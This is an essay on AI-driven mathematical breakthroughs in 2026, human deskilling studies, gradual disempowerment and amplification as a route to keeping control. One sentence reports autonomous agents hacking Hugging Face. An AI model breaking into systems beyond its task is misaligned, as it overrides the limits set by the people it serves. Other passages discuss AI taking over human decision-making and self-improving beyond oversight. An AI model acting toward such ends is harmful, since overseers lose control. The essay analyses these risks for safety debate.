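On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The agents' time adds up to about a hundred years of continuous work.

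People still strongly influenced what those agents did. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, amid rumours that Anthropic was about to solve one of the seven problems. Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes for a year with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster's own papers on fluid equations appeared the same day as OpenAI's announcement. Unless the dispute is settled, outsiders can't tell how much of the idea came from people.

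Three days later, 25 Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Mathematicians care about such problems because working on them usually leads to understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for that understanding.

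OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says almost all of them came from a simple prompt to a model, and they included two proofs of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it made progress on fewer than one in ten. That rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it left plenty for people to contribute.

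### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He had said after leaving university that proving the hypothesis was his dream. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, summarises the timeline in Alpöge's four-page note, which begins with one of OpenAI's results of 6 October and ends about six weeks later, on 16 November.

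The proof grew out of a method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a similar problem, with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Roughly, one constructs a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution one wants to count. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, there can be at most ten solutions. Differentiating the polynomial shows whether a zero is repeated. This test isn't available for whole numbers, because they have no useful derivative.

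Alpöge says he saw how to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them very new, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There they replaced repeated zeros with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which was √*X* links for a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this was one of tens of steps by Claude that astonished him, and that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him.

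His account is the main evidence of who did what, since he has not published his prompts or said how much computing power he used. He admits he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warned that it might make no sense.

The proof's correctness doesn't depend on his account. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, in 175,187 files according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The next day the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checking programs, two of which come with proofs that they can't accept a false argument. People still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis,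 because Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express.

Alpöge wrote that a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said the number was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* explains, and that the code was full of unnecessary material. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help write a 265-page explanation, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the explanation still lacks readable proofs of several steps.

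### Who contributed what

Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Others revived a chess players' term to call the work "centaur science", meaning discoveries that neither people nor machines could have made alone. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them.

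As with chess teams, the best test would be to run the machine alone. Nobody has published that test for the Riemann hypothesis, but two rough comparisons exist. In August, encouragement from Sumner, who is not a mathematician, got Claude to only two thirds of the zeros. In October, OpenAI's model produced the weaker form of the hypothesis from simple prompts. Both suggest that Alpöge's guidance made a difference. But he may have had a better model than Sumner, and he started from a result that OpenAI's model had just supplied. A model slightly better at choosing its own analogies might not have needed him.

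The comparison with a person working alone is also incomplete. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft of a different proof, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad of Stanford, thought it was credible and had no major gaps, though Masullo said it wasn't fit for submission. If the proof holds up, an unaided human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude mainly helped Alpöge do it faster. Alpöge took six weeks, about a hundredth of Masullo's time, but had also spent years learning the subject. That would be closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster, than to the strong kind.

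The balance between people and machines varied a great deal in the results of 2026.

| Result | What people supplied | What the models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| August: two thirds of the zeros | The problem, encouragement, a question and an expert check | The ideas, calculations, literature search and draft |
| September: Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The problem and, if Buckmaster is right, the method | The solution, from about 10,000 agents |
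| October: OpenAI's hundreds of results | Mostly a simple prompt for each problem | Nearly everything else |
| November: the Riemann hypothesis | The opening analogy and weeks of guidance | Many of the decisive steps |

"Machines with human helpers" describes the August and October work well. "Amplified person" fits the start of the November work, but less and less of what followed. Alpöge did more in November than OpenAI's staff had apparently done for most of their October problems, so the human share didn't shrink steadily from month to month. People seem to have contributed most on the hardest problem, where a simple prompt was not enough.

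Vinge described to Marshall an amplified person who wakes up to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis obvious, which is a stricter test. If machines got there by themselves, he expected breakthroughs that no ordinary human understood. Alpöge had a proof but had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in it. In this respect, the November result looked more like a breakthrough by machines, even though a person had helped produce it.

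### Proof and understanding

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the code, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who signed the September statement, said they had learned almost no mathematics from it. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him comparing the work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its discoverer didn't fully understand.

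The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), arguing that a real proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, the Lean code isn't yet a proof. But it already serves one purpose of a proof. Mathematicians had shown that many other results follow if the Riemann hypothesis or its general version is true, and they can now use those results without that assumption. Anyone whose definition excludes the code has to explain why it can still settle so much.

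Tao's strip-mining comparison also holds only if nobody goes back and studies the proofs. In a lecture that summer, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026), he had urged mathematicians to put less value on proving something first and more on digesting proofs, including finding the right proof to replace the first one. Sernau's shorter code and Rubinstein's explanation are early attempts at that. If they succeed, people may understand the Riemann hypothesis far sooner than they would have without AI, though from a machine's proof instead of their own search.

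The ability to prove theorems may also carry over to building AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says this is possible, but that the ability might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Cost is another obstacle, even where a test exists. Volunteers checked 17 million lines of Lean in about a day, while a promising change to a large model may need a very expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

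Deciding who deserves credit is hard. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its million-dollar prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

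## Whether people keep their skills and stay in control, 1993–2026

Alpöge guided Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but by his own account Claude far outpaced him near the end. People who prefer amplification to AI usually hope to avoid this. They think amplification is safer because people take part in it and so can see where it is going and change course.

Vinge looked for this kind of safety in 1993 and wasn't sure he had found it. In the best outcome he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would soften any injustice. They would be kind to anyone who chose to stay unaltered, and might even let those people feel like the masters of "godlike slaves".

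His first worry was that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", as the general feared in "Bookworm, Run!". He also thought evolution had left people inclined to see competition as deadly, even though losers today can often copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. He thought a creature built from scratch might be much gentler than an augmented human.

In 2005 Vinge credited a version of this second argument to his friend Mike Gannis, who said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted all of this except Gannis's trust in himself, and suggested two remedies. Since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, he wanted to encourage public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, partly because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual.

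Wide access to amplification would make an elite less likely without making anyone less aggressive. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use amplification to do great harm. If ten people have it, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is about 0.1%. If a million have it, about a hundred are dangerous, and the other 999,900 have to stop them. Wide access could therefore be safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether amplification helps defenders or attackers more.

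The case for a machine built from scratch is also weaker than it was in 1993. Language models learned from human writing, which is full of war, fraud and revenge, so they inherit something from people. A machine can also cause harm without enjoying conflict, since an agent might break into a computer because something on it would help with a task. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* mentions that autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

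Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, noted that many enthusiasts found intelligence amplification (IA) comforting. He didn't think extreme IA would be especially safe if it came abruptly, but he thought it could come gradually. A gradual change helps only if people can still judge what their machines do and their judgment still affects what happens.

### Essays, equations and code

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the most famous study of how AI affects its users, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tools. Connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes were related, was strongest in people without tools and weakest in ChatGPT users, who also had trouble quoting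 their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had worked unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity, and the researchers called the harm from relying on the tool "cognitive debt".

In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists cautioned against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a reliable version would need about 159 people. Kosmyna's group had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they corrected for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 false positives if there were no real effects. The fourth session also lacked a group that kept the same tool,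 so practice or familiarity with the topics may explain some of the differences.

People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools, which counts against the idea that every tool creates cognitive debt. Unsurprisingly, people remember less of a text they didn't compose. Stanković and colleagues found no strong evidence that using ChatGPT had made anyone's performance worse.

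In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested students' performance directly in a randomised trial. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised mathematics with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some with no AI. All then took a test without AI.

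KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than students without AI but did no better on the test. The hints seem to have prevented the harm without adding to what students learned. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, so they had little reason to change how they used it.

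In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults. In the first, some participants worked on 12 fraction problems with a GPT-5 sidebar that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while a group that never had AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

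Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers chose whom to count. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a weak participant with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand with three easy problems, and the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The table shows final scores in this experiment by how people said they had used the AI.

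| Use of the AI | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had it | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't prove that asking for answers caused the low scores. The four groups did about equally well on the three easy problems, but such a short test could miss differences in ability or determination. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some people may have been unwilling to work once they could no longer use the AI. The low scores could therefore reflect less effort rather than lost skill, though either would be a problem for an employer who relied on these people to check an AI's work.

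Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills people need for this kind of checking. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The programmers who had used AI scored 17% lower, or two grade points, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster on average. Some had spent more than 30% of the task time writing questions to the assistant.

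How programmers used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Those who had it write code and then worked to understand that code averaged 86% on the quiz. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24% and took the longest. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns of use, so each average comes from only a few people. They thought the programmers without AI learned more because they had to resolve their own errors.

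AI can help people learn when it gives them something to learn from, such as hints. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to work on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, but the difference between the two groups given hints was not significant. A more capable model doesn't necessarily teach better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many earlier experiments, found no reliable difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT.

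These experiments are short, but the most worrying possibility would take years to develop. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes a possible cycle in which students delegate work, become worse at it and then need to delegate more. The study's more senior students were no better at regulating their use of AI. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

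That evidence comes from real schoolwork, but it doesn't cover the whole population. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that AI companies can see what people do with their products but not whether they get better at working without AI. She proposes linking usage records, with users' consent, to tests taken without AI. Until someone does this, nobody can tell whether AI is eroding skills across society.

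### Colonoscopy without the AI

Experts could lose skills they already have, even if beginners learn well with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

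The researchers hadn't randomly chosen which doctors would be exposed to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They might have changed their habits instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

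A Norwegian trial helps separate lost skill from changed habits. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
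|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their apparent improvement after it was removed almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The experienced doctors' performance didn't change when the AI was introduced or when it was removed. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

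When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade after the AI is removed. If so, the Polish doctors still knew how to find adenomas but had become less watchful, which would be easier to reverse than forgetting.

Even a temporary loss of skill would matter, because hospitals would normally keep using the AI. The loss could also make the AI look better than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in such trials also used AI with other patients, and this had already lowered their unaided results by six points, only about two of the eight points would be an improvement on their results before AI.

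AI could also improve training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of skill if its machines improved enough. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, so 2% of cases end in error. If the reviewer gets worse and catches only 30%, the final error rate rises to 3.5%. But if the AI also improves and is wrong in only 2% of cases, the rate falls to 1.4%, so patients are safer than they were at the start. The same loss of skill is much riskier if the reviewer is there to catch an AI that pursues the wrong goal, because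 greater ability could make such an AI more dangerous and its behaviour harder to detect.

### People who want and machines that think

David Brin's answer was to leave the processing to computers and, in Vinge's paraphrase, "desire, setting goals and aims" to people. On this view, people can lose their skill at calculation or diagnosis and still be in charge, just as a company's owner can be in charge without knowing how to run its machines.

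But most goals depend on beliefs about what is possible and what each choice would lead to. A person can want to be healthy without knowing whether to have an operation. If the machine supplies the options and predicts their results, it also influences which option the person wants.

Ashby's way of counting selection gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose an AI reduces 1,000 possible plans to three and a person picks one. The whole selection takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the two parts are

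$$\underbrace{\log_2 \frac{1000}{3}}_{\text{AI}} \approx 8.4\ \text{bits}, \qquad \underbrace{\log_2 3}_{\text{person}} \approx 1.6\ \text{bits}$$

The person makes the final choice but does only about a sixth of the selecting. That may be fine if the 997 rejected plans were bad by the person's own standards. If the AI rejected them for another reason, the person might never find out. The person regains some control if they can ask for the rejected plans and understand why the AI rejected them, but using that control well takes the sort of judgment that Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested.

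Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, defend a more demanding version of Brin's division. Like Brin, they want people to set goals and make value judgments while AI handles large-scale patterns and fast inference. But they also think that people and AI must be able to constrain each other, and that the AI should justify its claims, state how uncertain it is and draw on varied sources. They object to delegating without a plan for which abilities people need to keep, though they accept some loss of skill, since writing and arithmetic also changed what people practised.

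They go further and argue that safety can't come from constraining AI as an outside system, because AI already shapes people's attention and choices. That describes someone who consults a chatbot all day well, but it fits less well when thousands of agents work unsupervised for days. People would still need a way to stop those agents, even in a well-designed partnership.

### Gradual disempowerment

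*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people as a whole could lose influence even if individuals keep their skills and command their own AI systems. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in AI or on power-seeking AI.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy and deciding what to read. But these institutions also depend on people to do the work. Companies need employees, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A ruler who mistreats everyone risks strikes, an empty treasury and soldiers who refuse to fire. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, each institution has less reason to serve people.

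Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and often give them less say. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others. For example, a company that earns its money with AI can spend some of it on lobbying, and a government that wants to protect human jobs may fear falling behind countries that don't. Each step may look sensible to the people taking it, even if few of them would have chosen the result.

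People could lose influence without getting poorer. Suppose wages make up 60% of an economy's income, and the economy grows tenfold while the share of wages falls to 6%. Total wages stay the same, but a general strike that once threatened most of the economy would now affect only a small part of it. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a rising standard of living wouldn't prove that people were still in control.

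In 1993, Vinge had already expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. He also mentioned the engineer Eric Drexler's fear that governments with powerful enough technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Vinge doubted that anyone could stop the Singularity, because a country that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first.

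One objection is that pensioners and children already have rights and receive a great deal from governments that don't need their labour. But working people have reasons to support these arrangements, because they expect to grow old and usually care about their children. It is less clear who would defend people's rights once nobody's work was needed. Laws and habits might last a long time anyway, especially if citizens strengthened them while they still had influence.

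Another reply is that giving everyone a loyal AI would solve the problem. The AI could warn people that they were losing influence, explain what to do and negotiate for them. People could also own shares in the machines and live on the income. This reply is the most serious difficulty for the argument, because people with such good advice seem unlikely to let themselves be pushed aside. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that well-advised people may still be unable to stop competing, just as countries in an arms race may all know that they would be better off stopping but not trust one another to stop. Shares are worth something only while governments enforce property rights, and many people own none.

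The argument is therefore strongest where competition is intense and agreements are hard to enforce. It is only a forecast, and anyone who expects people to remain essential to the economy has little reason to accept it. But it points to a danger in Brin's division of labour, which is that people can still have goals when nobody needs to take those goals into account.

### The dispute of November 2026

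In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much control to hand over to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* reports that he also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Earlier that month Sam Altman of OpenAI had said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer on the condition that "you are going to lose all agency and control and voice in the future".

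Neither man named Anthropic, but on 25 November the news site Axios linked their remarks to what it called a common view at the company, that "humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI systems". Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises the Axios report, which cited people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They said some employees thought people would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it.

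Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. Amodei wrote that even if autocracy made better or faster decisions than democracy, as its supporters have long claimed, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, and that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". A company spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude to preserve human control.

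The Straits Times set this beside Amodei's earlier remarks. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would become "the leaders" and give orders to people and to other AIs. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he said that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. His 2024 prediction doesn't show that he wants this to happen. The 2026 remark does express a wish, but he could mean that AI should drive cars or read scans, not that it should make laws.

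Amodei himself distinguished an AI that governs from one that completes a task, such as designing a drug. Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?* reports that he also thought companies might need to slow or stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt, and that people should remain free to do some things themselves even when AI does them better. He accused rivals of repeating that "AI should be just a tool" without making their products any different.

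The three executives said much the same thing about governing. Their public statements leave open whether handing over enough separate tasks would amount to handing over control. Kulveit and colleagues think it could. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the ministers, forecast the results and ran the services, elected officials might still sign everything without being able to judge any of it.

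AI companies face the same problem in their own research. Each competing company has a commercial reason to let its models do a little more of the work on their successors. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that the company didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that "we may want limits" on such self-improvement, but he didn't say where the limits should be.

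### Amplification as a safety plan

Some people hope to stay in control by becoming more intelligent themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky considered this in his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008). He said he would be pleasantly surprised if augmented humans arrived first and built a safe AI. But evolution hadn't designed the brain to be upgraded, he argued, and he compared improving it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building an AI from scratch might be easier, as building the aeroplane might be. If so, he warned, waiting for augmented humans before working on safe AI could be fatal, because someone else would build an unsafe AI in the meantime.

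Vinge had thought the reverse in 1993, when he expected IA to be easier because people already had the hardest parts of a mind. Both views could be right about different kinds of amplification, since giving someone a better tool is easier than making large changes to their brain.

Yudkowsky later supported enhancing human intelligence first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe, and call for an international halt to its development. They suggest using the time to make people smarter, since much smarter researchers might solve the problem, or at least recognise when a proposed solution wouldn't work. A halt would answer his 2008 objection, because augmented humans would no longer have to win a race. But the plan would then depend on governments enforcing a ban for a long time.

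Enhanced people might also use their abilities to build AI faster. Vinge's worry about competition applies here, because intelligence doesn't guarantee caution. Someone who is better at finding flaws in a plan may also be better at finding reasons to ignore them. The proposal therefore needs a way to choose or persuade the right people as well as a way to enhance them.

Elon Musk wants people to merge with AI instead of waiting for its development to stop. He has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave humans "like pet Labradors". He describes the brain as having an older part that produces drives and a cortex that thinks, and he wants to add a digital layer that would serve both. This is close to Brin's picture. Musk has also argued that if enough people were connected this way, they would collectively be the AI, and no small group could control it. This resembles Vinge's 2005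 remedy of wide access.

If the digital layer worked, people would have a stake in what AI did and could follow more of it. But connecting an AI with bad goals to someone's brain wouldn't fix those goals, and the implant would give the AI a new way to influence that person. Much of the danger that merging was meant to prevent would already be gone if the AI's goals were good. Merging would help most against the danger of other people controlling the AI, but only if users controlled their own part of the system. A company that ran the digital layer for a billion people would have more power over them than any company has now.

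Even a good plan may come too late. If METR's time horizon for AI kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double ten times in three years, going from 27 hours to

$$27 \times 2^{10} \approx 27{,}600\ \text{hours}$$

or nearly 14 years of full-time work. The trend may not last, but three years is a short time in which to develop an implant, test it on healthy people and train them to use it. Enhancing embryos would take about two decades, even with a method that worked today.

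Defenders of amplification can reply that slow methods are worth starting in case AI progress stalls or governments agree to a halt. They can also point out that software doesn't require surgery or waiting for a child to grow up. A program that explains an AI's proof, finds the weakest step in its plan or shows what it left out could help people follow events this year, which is what Vinge wanted from IA in 2005. The most capable programs for this are AI models, so users would need some way to check them too.
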